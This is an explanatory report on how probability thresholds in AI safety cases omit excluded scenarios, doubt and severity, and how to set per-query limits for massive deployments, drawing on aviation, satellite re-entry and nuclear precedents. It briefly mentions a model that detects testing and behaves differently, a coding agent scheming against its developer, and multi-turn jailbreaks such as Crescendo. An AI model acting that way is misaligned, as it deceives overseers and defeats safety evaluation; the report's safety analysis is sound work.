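# How confidence thresholds in safety arguments leave out tail risk, and how to set them for systems used at massive scale

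## What a claim of safety "with probability one minus delta" says

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms, and someone who can refuse approval reads them before the system runs. Since 2024, researchers and developers have been adapting the practice to frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models.

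A safety case often ends with the claim that the system behaves acceptably "with probability 1 − δ", where δ (delta) is a small number such as 0.001. To reach this claim, the authors list the ways the system could go wrong, drop the ones that look too unlikely to model, and test the rest. Authors use the phrase for two quite different quantities, and neither accounts for the dropped scenarios or for how bad a failure would be.

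### Where safety cases come from, and where AI has got to

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Britain's nuclear industry adopted the first safety cases in 1965, eight years after the Windscale fire. This was part of a move away from checking compliance with fixed rules. Regulators would set goals, and operators, who knew their plants best, would work out how to meet them and argue that they had. Other industries followed after their own disasters: offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after King's Cross and Clapham, and most recently high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

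Safety cases have less evidence behind them than their reputation suggests. Habli and colleagues favour them, but concede that industries adopt them on their apparent merits and that critics find no robust evidence that they work as a form of regulation. The review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan in 2006 showed that a safety case can also become mere paperwork.

A safety case usually contains claims, arguments and evidence, as described in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the model cannot carry out this attack". Evidence is a test result or some other established fact, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. The probability 1 − δ is part of the claim, and it is only as reliable as the argument that supports it.

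Clymer and colleagues wrote one of the early frameworks for frontier AI, *Safety Cases* (2024). They have the developer split a deployment into subsystems, such as a model plus the classifier that monitors its outputs, and argue that each has an acceptably low probability of causing an unacceptable outcome by itself. The developer then argues the same for the ways the subsystems interact. Buhl and colleagues, in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), want developers to explain why a system is "safe enough", which they equate with posing no unacceptable risk. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argued in *Safety Cases* that such documents could support the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises by AI companies. Google DeepMind (2025) then made safety cases part of its release procedure. A model with capabilities the company classes as critical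 can go to general release only if a corporate governance body approves its safety case.

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for results. Ideally, that documentation would amount to a safety case. But the company calls safety cases "an aspirational north star we are building towards", and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. The guidelines do include some concrete checks. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, lists a written dissent by a colleague who is not an author, a veto for each senior reviewer,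 and an automatic pause in training when a priority alert goes unanswered.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI safety cases rely on tests made around deployment, whereas an aeroplane is fit to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development. A safety case built on such tests contains little evidence beyond an observed failure rate. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18 by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, adds the complaint that nobody has settled what rate would be acceptable. It lists ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety, and the first is the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and of risk thresholds.

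### Two readings of one phrase

A hypothetical operator runs an assistant that answers 1 billion queries a day, or 3.65 × 10¹¹ a year. The operator will accept at most 0.1 expected severe failures a year, or one a decade on average, where "severe" means comparable in seriousness to causing deaths. The operator receives a safety case that concludes the assistant is safe with probability 0.999.

A claim of safety with probability 99.9% could mean that each query has at most a one in a thousand chance of failing. For a system that handles a billion queries a day, the safety case would then allow an average of up to a million failures a day.

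The 99.9% could instead be a degree of confidence in some other bound, perhaps "at most one query in a trillion fails". Most likely, the assistant then almost never fails, but there is one chance in a thousand that the bound is false and the failure rate is unknown. The same sentence can have either meaning, and a reader who mistakes one for the other will misjudge the failure rate by many orders of magnitude.

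Both readings are in current use. *CENTRY* (2026), a model for estimating AI risk continuously, applies the first to a whole run. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, three components of risk all stay within their limits at every one of T future steps. The simplest way to meet this guarantee is to allow each component a failure probability of δ/(3T) at each step, minus a margin for calibration error. With δ = 0.03 and 1,000 steps, δ/(3T) is one in 100,000. Even under the success-rate reading, then, a claim has to specify whether δ covers a whole run or a single step, because the same δ is far stricter for a run.

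Safety engineers mostly build the second reading into the claim. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) repeats a standard definition in which a claim limits both the value of some property and the uncertainty that the value lies within that limit. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for more rigorous safety cases, gives the typical example, a claim with a stated confidence that the probability of failure on demand (the chance that the system fails when someone calls on it) is no more than x.

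Better evidence can support both a lower claimed failure rate and more confidence in an existing claim, and people in aviation had puzzled over whether extra work on software justified the first or only the second. The software standard DO-178C requires more work for more dangerous software, with 71 objectives at Level A, its strictest. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that this work raises our confidence in one fixed claim, that the software contains no faults. So a developer who has done more checking has not automatically justified a lower failure rate, and may only have more reason to trust the rate already claimed.

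### Three numbers in a certificate

In this report, a safety case's "certificate" is its numerical conclusion. A usable certificate needs three numbers, and it helps to give each its own letter.

The failure-rate bound, ε (epsilon), is the claimed upper limit on the probability that a single query leads to the failure in question. For the assistant, the claim is that at most one in a trillion queries of the kinds the analysts studied leads to a severe failure, so ε = 10⁻¹².

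The excluded probability, η (eta), is the total probability of the scenarios the analysts left out. Suppose they set aside queries in languages that nobody on the team could read, and these make up one query in 100 million. Then η = 10⁻⁸, which amounts to ten queries a day for a system that receives a billion.

The doubt, δ, is the probability that the claimed bound is false. It could be false because the team tested a slightly different version of the model from the one now running, for example, or because the model detected that it was being tested and behaved differently. If the team puts the chance of any such mistake at one in a thousand, then δ = 10⁻³ and its confidence, 1 − δ, is 99.9%.

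The letters mean different things in different papers, so a reader has to check how each one is used. In CENTRY, δ is a total failure probability for a run, not doubt in the sense used here. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025), which deals with AI that acts in the physical world, keeps the quantities separate but gives them other names. It adds three error terms to the failure rate in a sample of scenarios: two for inaccuracies in the model of which scenarios occur, and one for estimating an average from a finite sample. The sum has to stay below a threshold θ (theta), which corresponds to ε. But the inequality covers only scenarios outside a region Ω (omega). The probability that a scenario falls in Ω is η, which the certificate does not include.

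### Uncertainty about the system and about ourselves

ε and δ reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is about what the system will do. Even if we knew the assistant's exact failure rate, we couldn't predict which query would fail. Epistemic uncertainty is about our own assessment, including whether the failure rate is what we think it is and whether the tests measured it at all.

For example, the next roll of a fair die is uncertain, and no amount of study will change that. If the die may be loaded, there is a second uncertainty, which study does reduce. Over many rolls, the luck of a fair die averages out, but a loaded die is loaded on every roll. A mistake in the safety case for the assistant is like the loading, because it applies to all 3.65 × 10¹¹ queries in the year.

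The source of a confidence figure determines which kind of uncertainty it covers. Suppose testers put 3 million randomly chosen queries to the assistant and see no failure. Standard statistics then allows them to report, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below one in a million. The 5% covers bad luck in the draw of test queries, but not the possibility that those queries differed from real ones or that the scoring missed failures. (Strictly, the 95% is a property of the testing procedure, and turning it into a probability that the bound is true takes a further assumption about which failure rates were plausible beforehand.) *Assurance 2.0* addresses this by splitting the argument into two legs. One covers the confidence that comes from the extent of testing, which it classes as aleatory. The other covers epistemic doubts, including whether the reliability model was valid and properly applied.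 The δ in a certificate ought to cover both legs, but a percentage copied from a test report covers only the first.

Whether an unstudied scenario turns up on a given query is a matter of chance, but the excluded probability η is someone's estimate of how often that happens. How good the estimate can be depends heavily on the case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) applies Assurance 2.0 to a coding agent that schemes against its developer and to a superintelligence that does not yet exist. For the coding agent, analysts can list the routes to harm fairly easily and can at least begin to say what the list omits. For the superintelligence, any figure for η would be close to a guess.

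### What the headline number leaves out

Now put the three together in the harshest way. Count every query in an excluded scenario as a failure, and if the bound is false, count every query whatsoever as a failure. The probability that a randomly chosen query ends in a severe failure is then at most

ε + η + δ = 10⁻¹² + 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻³ = 0.001000010001.

The 1 at the far right is ε, the advertised number. A safety case that reports only ε = 10⁻¹² omits the doubt δ, which is a billion times larger, and making ε another thousand times smaller would make no noticeable difference.

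This is a worst case. An assistant that failed on every query would quickly be withdrawn, so a false bound probably means a failure rate worse than ε but far below 1. The fault-freeness argument uses a less pessimistic calculation, in which the chance of failure on a random demand is the probability that the software has a fault multiplied by the chance that it fails if it has one. That second factor may be tiny, but anyone who wants credit for it has to argue for it, and a safety case that never mentions δ does not make that argument.

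We should usually expect η and δ to be larger than ε. Testing and engineering reduce ε directly, and over millions of trials they can reduce it a great deal. Getting δ down to 10⁻¹² would require arguments so reliable that only one in a trillion was wrong, and people do not write arguments that reliable about new technology.

AI also adds sources of error that were less common in older engineering. Lee and colleagues point out that some capabilities come to light only after training or deployment, so the list of scenarios is incomplete in ways its writers cannot see (this counts toward η). They also note that an outside supplier may update a model without notice, so that a sound argument no longer describes the system in use (this counts toward δ). Outsiders have even more reason for doubt, because, as Tang (2026) observes in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, they cannot at present confirm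 that the model a laboratory tested is the one they are using. Clymer, in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, describes problems rare enough to escape evaluations but common enough to occur in deployment, which are a particular concern for a system with a billion queries a day.

### The same certificate for very different harms

Even a certificate that reports all three numbers honestly doesn't measure harm. Two systems can both have ε = 10⁻¹², η = 10⁻⁸ and δ = 10⁻³ when one fails by giving a rude answer and the other by giving working help with a weapon that kills thousands. The certificate accounts for severity only through the definition of "failure", which its writers choose before they start counting. A threshold that would be absurdly strict for rudeness may therefore be reckless for weapons.

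Some safety cases handle this by making severity a separate claim. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) is about an AI agent that developers train to be honest by having it argue in a structured game. The case rests on four claims: the agent has become good at the game, good play implies that it is mostly honest, it will not become significantly less honest in use, and the deployment context tolerates some errors. Only the last claim addresses severity. If the agent were moved from summarising research papers to controlling a chemical plant, its measured honesty might not change, but the case for deploying it would fail.

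Defining failure narrowly helps, but harms still vary within any definition. The operator's limit of 0.1 severe failures a year excludes the rude answers, but it counts an incident that kills one person and an incident that kills ten thousand as one severe failure each. Distinguishing them requires a measure of loss, such as the average loss in the worst cases, which no probability threshold provides.

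## Converting a per-query failure rate into total risk

The assistant's certificate puts an upper bound on the failure rate per query, but its operator has set a limit on total risk for a whole year. To convert the per-query rate into yearly risk, we name the unit the rate refers to, count how many units the deployment will run in a year, and apply one of two short formulas. The arithmetic is easy, and most mistakes come from choosing the wrong unit or treating failures as independent when one failure makes others more likely.

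### Unit, exposure, formula

A failure rate needs a unit. For a language model, the unit could be a token (the word fragment a model produces at each step), a turn (one message and its reply), a conversation, a step taken by an agent, a user or a year. Suppose an assistant answers a billion queries a day and its answers average 500 tokens. A bound of 10⁻¹² per query allows one failure every thousand days on average. A bound of 10⁻¹² per token allows 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ failures per answer, or one failure every two days on average.

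The exposure, n, is the number of units in the period that matters. It has to include queries no human typed, such as automatic retries and calls from other software. An agent that takes 200 steps to book a trip adds 200 to n if the rate is per step, and 1 if the rate is per task.

If each query fails with probability ε, the expected number of failures in n queries is nε. This is because a query that scores 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't has an expected score of ε, and the expected total is the sum of the expected scores.

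For the chance of at least one failure, start with the chance of none. One query succeeds with probability 1 − ε. If failures are independent, all n succeed with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−nε).

The approximation is very good when ε is small. When nε = 1, it gives 1 − 1/e, or 63%. For the assistant, with its billion queries a day, the two formulas give:

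| ε per query | Expected failures a day | Expected failures a year | Chance of at least one in a day | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 365,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 365 | 63% | almost 100% |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 0.365 | 0.1% | 31% |

The last row is the assistant's own certificate. A rate of one in a trillion allows 0.365 severe failures a year, but the operator will accept only 0.1. The 0.365 figure doesn't account for the 3,650 queries a year that fall in the excluded languages.

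If a system answers n queries a day and each fails with probability ε, the expected number of failures a day is nε, whether or not failures are independent. The chance of at least one failure does depend on how failures are related. It ranges from ε, if all the queries in a day fail together or not at all, to nε, if no two failures ever fall on the same day. Independent failures give a value between these extremes. A cautious analyst can therefore use nε as an upper limit on the chance of any failure.

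### From a turn to a conversation

The same formula converts a failure rate per turn into a rate per conversation. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on it for this use in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, which studies attackers who work on a chatbot over several turns. They wanted a certified bound, meaning a guaranteed minimum probability that the chatbot stays safe against any attacker of a defined kind, including one who reads each reply before writing the next message.

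If each turn stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε, then k turns all stay safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 0.05, this guarantee falls to 0.60 after 10 turns, 0.36 after 20 and 0.08 after 50. Keeping it at 0.9 or higher limits the conversation to two turns. Liu and colleagues also prove that the bound can't be improved in general, because a system whose turns each fail independently with probability ε matches it exactly.

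To do better, they need some structure in the conversation, and their main idea is to group similar conversation states into "modes". The plain product applies the worst failure rate to every turn. With modes, an analyst can apply a low rate to turns that stay within a mode and a higher one to turns that cross into another. In their example, 3 of 20 turns are crossings. Turns within a mode are safe with probability 0.98 and crossings with probability 0.7, which gives 0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³ ≈ 0.24. The plain product, with 0.9 as the worst case for any turn, gives 0.12.

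The example isn't quite consistent, because a crossing is also a turn and can't be less safe than the worst case. With 0.9 for the crossings, the bound would be about 0.52, so the idea could help more than the example suggests. But the gain depends on the limit of three crossings. An attacker who can force a crossing at every turn lowers the bound back to 0.9²⁰.

The second idea, "safety persistence", adds less than the paper suggests. It uses the probability β that a turn leaves the conversation safe and also keeps most of its distance from unsafe states. The paper presents βᵏ as an improvement whenever β exceeds the worst-case chance of staying safe. By the paper's own definitions, β can't exceed that chance, because a turn that meets both conditions must also stay safe. For one model, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the estimate of β is higher, 0.79 against 0.78, but 100 samples per mode are far too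 few to resolve a difference of 0.01.

In tests on six models, the full method produced bounds 1.2 to 1.3 times as high as the plain product at 5 turns, and about 1.6 to 1.8 times as high at 10. The best result was for GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced. Its bound rose from 0.44 to 0.55 at 5 turns and from 0.20 to 0.32 at 10. With a bound of 0.32, up to 68% of attacked conversations could still go wrong. The guarantee also covers only attackers who change a few characters (at most ε, in the paper's notation) in a known harmful prompt. It doesn't cover Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually from innocent requests, against which GPT-4o stayed safe in 62% of ten-turn trials.

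These are rates under attack, so multiplying them by a billion ordinary queries would make no sense. In ordinary traffic, reliability decays only slightly over a conversation. At ε = 10⁻⁹ per turn, about 2 in 100 million 20-turn conversations fail, and k × ε is an accurate enough estimate of the failure rate for k turns.

### Unequal queries

Real queries aren't equally risky. If query i fails with probability pᵢ, the expected number of failures is the sum of the pᵢ, and with independent failures the chance of at least one is

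1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ),

where ∏ means that we multiply the terms for all n queries. An average is enough for the first quantity, since the sum is just n times the average. For the second it can mislead a little. A billion queries that each fail with probability 10⁻⁹ give a 63% chance of at least one failure. If one query is certain to fail and the rest are perfectly safe, the average is the same and the chance is 100%. An uneven spread can only raise the figure, and when every pᵢ is small it hardly changes it.

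The average does hide where the failures fall. Suppose one query in 10 million concerns a particular drug interaction, the assistant gets 1% of those badly wrong, and it never fails on anything else. The average rate is 10⁻⁹. The assistant receives 100 of these queries a day and fails on one of them, so the people who ask face a risk of 1 in 100, ten million times the average. A random test of 3 million queries would probably include none of them. If a news story makes the question ten times as common, failures rise tenfold although nobody has touched the model. (Forecasting the worst query from a limited test takes different statistics, which come later.)

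OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI called such conversations extremely rare. But ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025), so these shares correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week. Weekly users had passed 900 million by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the shares stayed the same, the totals would have risen to about 630,000 and 1.35 million.

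These figures change a good deal depending on whether they count users or messages. Signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.07% of users but only 0.01% of messages, because a user counts if even one message in the week qualifies. If each flagged message came from a different user, an average of seven messages per user per week would produce the 0.07% figure. If the average is higher, some users must have sent more than one flagged message. Multiplying the weekly figure of 1.2 million by 52 would not give a reliable yearly figure, because many of the same people may appear week after week.

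The shares describe who is talking to ChatGPT, not how often it answers them badly. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI scored the new model's answers as 91% compliant with its guidelines, up from 77%. But it chose those conversations because they were likely to cause mistakes, and it warned that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. For ordinary traffic it gave only a relative improvement, an estimated 65% fewer non-compliant answers. Without the absolute rate, we can't use the shares to calculate the number of harmful answers.

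The exposure is also uncertain. To catch most of the real cases, OpenAI has to accept some false alarms, which can outnumber the real cases when a condition is rare. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.07% of healthy users would produce all 560,000 flagged users even if there were no real cases. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement have a large effect and that its estimates may change substantially.

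The total still determines how much help an operator has to provide. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the millions of messages it has to review. That group could not have estimated its workload from a rate of 0.05% of messages alone.

### Retries and copied prompts

People who don't get the answer they want try again. If a harmful request succeeds 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, and someone who makes 300 has a 95% chance. The expected number of failures already accounts for these retries if n counts every attempt and ε comes from traffic that includes such people. An ε measured on users who ask only once will be too low.

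The calculation becomes even less accurate when users copy each other's prompts. Suppose a user stumbles on a prompt that makes the assistant fail badly and posts it, and ten thousand people use it before the operator blocks it. The discovery was a rare accident, but it made the other failures nearly certain.

If discoveries occur at a rate of 10⁻¹² per query, the operator can expect 0.365 of them a year. If each discovery is used 10,000 times, the expected number of failures is about 3,650 a year, but the chance of a year with no failures is still 69%, the same as without copying. The operator could go two or three years without an incident and then have 10,000 in a week. The formula nε is still correct if ε includes the copies, which makes it 10⁻⁸, but nobody could measure that value during the years without failures.

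A shared fault can have the same effect without any copying. Two researchers at the US Federal Reserve, writing in a personal capacity, analyse this for fleets of AI agents. Insurers rely on independent losses, which partly cancel out in a large pool, so that the average loss becomes steadier as the pool grows. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove that this breaks down in their model when every agent runs on the same underlying AI model. The average loss in the worst cases then has a floor that remains however large the fleet becomes. Their numbers are illustrative and they haven't calibrated them to real deployments, so the result tells us that the floor exists and little about its height. The assistant is an extreme case, since one model answers all of its queries. (An error in ε itself is also shared by every query, which a later section deals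 with.)

### A limit for each satellite

Space regulators have already faced a per-unit risk limit that became inadequate as the number of units grew. When old satellites and rocket stages fall back into the atmosphere, parts of some reach the ground. Under a 2001 US guideline, such a re-entry is acceptable if the risk of a casualty (a death or serious injury) is below 1 in 10,000. Several other space agencies and regulators have adopted the same limit.

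The limit was reasonable for the handful of large objects that regulators had in mind. But if 10,000 objects each just meet it, the expected number of casualties is one, and the chance of at least one is 63%. Satellite operators now plan constellations of thousands of satellites and replace each one after about five years, so n keeps growing as long as the constellation exists.

*Report on Mega-Constellations to the Government of Canada* (2021) describes how regulators missed this problem. The original satellites of Starlink, SpaceX's internet service, each had a casualty risk of about 1 in 20,000. This was well within the limit, and the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved them on that basis. The overall risk became clear only afterwards, and SpaceX now intends its satellites to burn up completely.

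The US Federal Aviation Administration's report to Congress, *Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Proposed Large Constellations* (2023), estimated the total risk assuming that 12 planned constellations would be fully in place by 2035. If debris from Starlink satellites survives re-entry, 28,000 hazardous fragments would reach the ground each year, injuring or killing an expected 0.6 people. If the satellites burn up completely, the risk barely rises above today's. SpaceX rejected the first scenario in a letter that called the claims "preposterous, unjustified, and inaccurate", according to a CNN story carried by KTVZ.

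Most of the disagreement is about a single assumption that covers thousands of nearly identical satellites. If it is wrong for one, it is probably wrong for all of them, just as a flaw in the assistant would affect every query that touches it. Even a small flaw can make the total risk large. David's *Satellite megaconstellations continue to grow. Could their debris fall on us?* describes a 2026 study in *Space Policy* in which researchers assumed that each of 73,369 planned satellites drops only the minimum lethal amount of debris. They found a 40% chance of at least one casualty. By the formula above, that corresponds to about 0.51 expected casualties, or 7 in a million per satellite, so every satellite would be well below the 1 in 10,000 limit.

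Pardini and Anselmo (2026), in *The risk on the ground and in the airspace*, also added up the risk from 2,355 uncontrolled re-entries between 2010 and 2024. Because the risk varied widely between objects, they multiplied the area each object's surviving debris would endanger by a figure for how many people live beneath its orbit. They summed the results to get the expected number of casualties, E, and took 1 − e^(−E) as the chance of at least one. Three of their four debris models gave 5% to 7% for 2024, about three times the level of the 2010s, and 24% to 28% for the whole fifteen years. The fourth gave 10% for 2024. They consider the results accurate to within a factor of 2 or 3. Much of the error comes from formulas they applied to every object, so including more objects won't average it out.

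*Unnecessary risks created by uncontrolled rocket reentries* (Byers, Wright and colleagues, 2022) argues that the limit is arbitrary and takes no account of the growing number of launches, and shows that regulators often waive it. The US Air Force waived the requirements for 37 of its 66 launches between 2011 and 2018. NASA waived them for a 2015 launch with an estimated casualty risk of 1 in 600, which adds as much to total risk as about 17 launches that just meet the limit.

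The FAA points out that a limit on total risk would be hard to administer. A regulator with an annual limit would have to decide whether early applicants can use it all up, whether everyone gets an equal share, and whether a satellite counts in the year it goes up or the year it comes down. These problems are real, but they concern how to divide the limit and don't make the total risk any smaller. The FAA also noticed that, in comments to the FCC, companies with large constellations preferred a limit per spacecraft, while commenters without them preferred a cumulative one. Operators of large AI systems have the same incentive as the companies with large constellations, and for them it favors quoting a failure rate per query.

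Total risk can grow faster than n. When satellites collide in orbit, the debris can cause further collisions, so each new satellite adds more risk than the last. *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations* (2026) modelled 16 constellations and found that nine were large enough that each could threaten safe use of its orbit on its own, even with good operating practices. One of the nine had only 528 satellites. Neither nε nor the independence formula would reveal such a critical size, because both treat per-unit risk as constant.

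### When the per-query figure is the right one

The per-query rate is a good starting point for a person who wants to know their own risk before deciding whether to use the assistant. Suppose 100 million people each send it 10 queries a day. At ε = 10⁻⁹, each person's yearly risk is 3.65 × 10⁻⁶, or about 1 in 270,000, which someone could reasonably accept. Across all users, the operator should expect 365 severe failures a year. The individual figure assumes that the person's queries resemble the average, which isn't true for someone in a mental health crisis.

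A per-query failure rate is the fair way to compare two models on the same traffic. Another argument for using it is that benefits, like total risk, grow with the number of queries. If a query is worth its risk once, it's hard to see why it would stop being worth it because a billion other people are asking too. A limit on total failures also penalizes a system merely for being popular. If ten small operators with the same failure rate split its traffic equally, each would have a tenth of the total, but the public would be no safer.

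I find this argument persuasive only when the people who take the risk are the people who benefit, and when failures stay separate. Falling satellites meet neither condition very well. The FAA nonetheless suggests that individual risk is the better measure because casualties are so rare. It estimates that in 2021 there was about a 7% chance that debris would seriously injure or kill someone, but puts any one person's risk at 7.5 × 10⁻¹¹, or 1 in 13 billion. Dividing by the world's eight billion people makes almost any total look negligible. The published figure also doesn't match the 2021 estimate, since dividing that year's 0.072 expected casualties by the world's population gives a risk about eight times smaller. It fits the FAA's forecast for 2035 better.

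The people below don't share the risk equally, either. Byers and colleagues estimate that abandoned rocket bodies are at least three times as likely to re-enter over the latitudes of Jakarta, Dhaka, Mexico City, Bogotá and Lagos as over those of Washington, New York, Beijing and Moscow, although the major spacefaring countries launch most of the rockets. The assistant's most serious failures could likewise harm people who have never used it. If it helps someone build a weapon, a failure rate per query or per user does not measure the risk to the people the weapon could kill.

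## Setting a total risk limit and working back to a threshold

An operator who has decided how much harm is tolerable in a year can work back to the failure rate that each query has to meet. The assistant's operator accepts 0.1 severe failures a year over 3.65 × 10¹¹ queries, so each query may fail with a probability of at most

ε = 0.1 ÷ (3.65 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹³.

The figure in the assistant's certificate is 10⁻¹², which is almost four times too high. The hard part is defending the numbers used in the division, which other industries have been doing for decades.

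### Choosing the inputs

The operator first has to define the harm precisely enough that two people reading the same incident report would agree on whether it counts. "Comparable in seriousness to causing deaths" is too vague. It leaves unclear whether to count a suicide if the person was already at risk before the conversation, or a failed attempt to build a weapon. The operator should settle the definition before testing starts, because narrowing it makes any limit easier to meet without making anyone safer.

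The operator next has to choose a tolerable total, which no calculation can supply. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, call this a social and political issue that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. People tolerate more deaths from cars than from trains or aircraft. The paper also cites a judgement that deaths caused by self-driving cars are tolerable only at a hundredth of the rate for human drivers. The operator's 0.1 is the same kind of choice, and others can reasonably expect the operator to say who made it and what they compared it with.

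After dividing the total risk limit by the exposure, the operator divides the result among the separate ways the system can fail. If there are ten with equal shares, the limit for each is 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ per query. As long as the list is complete and each failure stays within its share, the total risk stays within the limit, even if the failures are related. An unlisted failure would add to the total, so it is prudent to reserve part of the limit for it. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the ordinary machinery of a global service, such as the system that distributes updates, also uses up part of the limit and leaves less for the AI.

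### Counting only the hazardous queries

Most queries have no realistic way of ending in a death. Suppose that 1 query in 100,000 is hazardous, meaning that a bad enough answer could cause severe harm. The assistant then receives 3.65 million hazardous queries a year, and each may fail with probability

0.1 ÷ (3.65 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁸.

This reduces the amount of testing needed. To support the limit for all queries with 95% confidence, testers would need to run about 11 trillion random queries without a failure. To support the limit for hazardous queries, they would need to run about 110 million hazardous queries without a failure, which is still as many as the assistant receives in 30 years.

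The tolerable total hasn't changed, however, so the operator is now claiming that the other 99,999 queries in every 100,000 contribute almost nothing to it. If those queries failed at a rate of 10⁻¹³, they would add 0.036 failures a year, more than a third of the limit. Testing can't establish a rate that low, so the operator needs a reason why no answer to such a query could do severe harm. Even a request for a recipe could lead the assistant to recommend a poisonous mushroom. The operator therefore has to sort queries by the worst answer they could receive, whatever the user seems to want.

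The size of the hazardous share matters just as much, because a smaller share gives a looser limit:

| Hazardous share of queries | Hazardous queries a year | Highest failure rate for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 365 million | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.65 million | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 in 10 million | 36,500 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |

An operator who wants an easy target may be tempted to undercount hazardous queries. If the true share of hazardous queries is ten times the claimed share, a system that exactly meets its threshold will produce ten times the tolerable number of failures. The operator should therefore use a cautious upper estimate of the share, based on real traffic, and has to measure it again as use changes.

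People who want dangerous help also disguise their requests or split them into innocent-looking parts. Suppose the operator gives extra protection only to queries that a classifier flags as hazardous, and the classifier misses 1% of the hazardous ones. About 36,500 hazardous queries a year are then treated as ordinary. If one in a thousand of those ends in a severe failure, there are about 36 severe failures a year, hundreds of times the limit, however well the assistant handles the queries that the classifier catches.

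### How aviation reached one in a billion

In aviation, a failure that would be catastrophic for the aircraft must have an average probability below one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the agency's guidance for aircraft manufacturers, includes a history of the figure.

This method goes back to the certification of Concorde. British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that hazards in the design of aircraft systems caused 10% of these, which gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all systems together. They considered it impractical to check that limit directly by analysing every hazard on the aircraft and adding up the results, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 systems-related failure conditions that could be catastrophic. Dividing the limit equally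 among them gave each a limit of 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The inputs were rough. Europe's aviation authorities said in their guidance, *AMJ 25.1309*, that they had assumed the figure of about 100 "arbitrarily". Accounts of the accident rate also differ. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, aircraft systems were causing four accidents per 10 million hours, so a limit of one was a fourfold improvement. In the FAA's account, the limit matched the existing rate.

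Like a limit per query, the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour allows more accidents as people fly more. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 60,000 hours, a failure condition that just meets the limit would be expected to occur 0.06 times in the life of the fleet, which most people would call negligible. If all 100 conditions just met it, the expected number of catastrophic accidents would be six.

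Besides the numerical limit, the FAA keeps an older rule that no single failure may lead to catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. A manufacturer also can't rely on a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ if experience indicates that the failure can occur. The FAA says the figures aren't targets for the accident rate. It has kept them unchanged since Concorde because combining them with design rules and engineering judgement has produced acceptable safety in service.

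Aviation's record doesn't show that dividing a risk budget is enough to make a system safe. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute modern aircraft accidents to mistakes in setting the safety requirements, and none to software that failed to meet them. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose developers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. A threshold for the assistant would have the same weakness if the operator's list of ways to fail were wrong. The assistant may also break the single-failure rule if nothing independent checks the model's answer before it reaches the user.

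### Reactors and rockets

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission based its safety goals on the risks that people already face. A nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. Regulators still use the goals' original background rates, which date from the 1980s.

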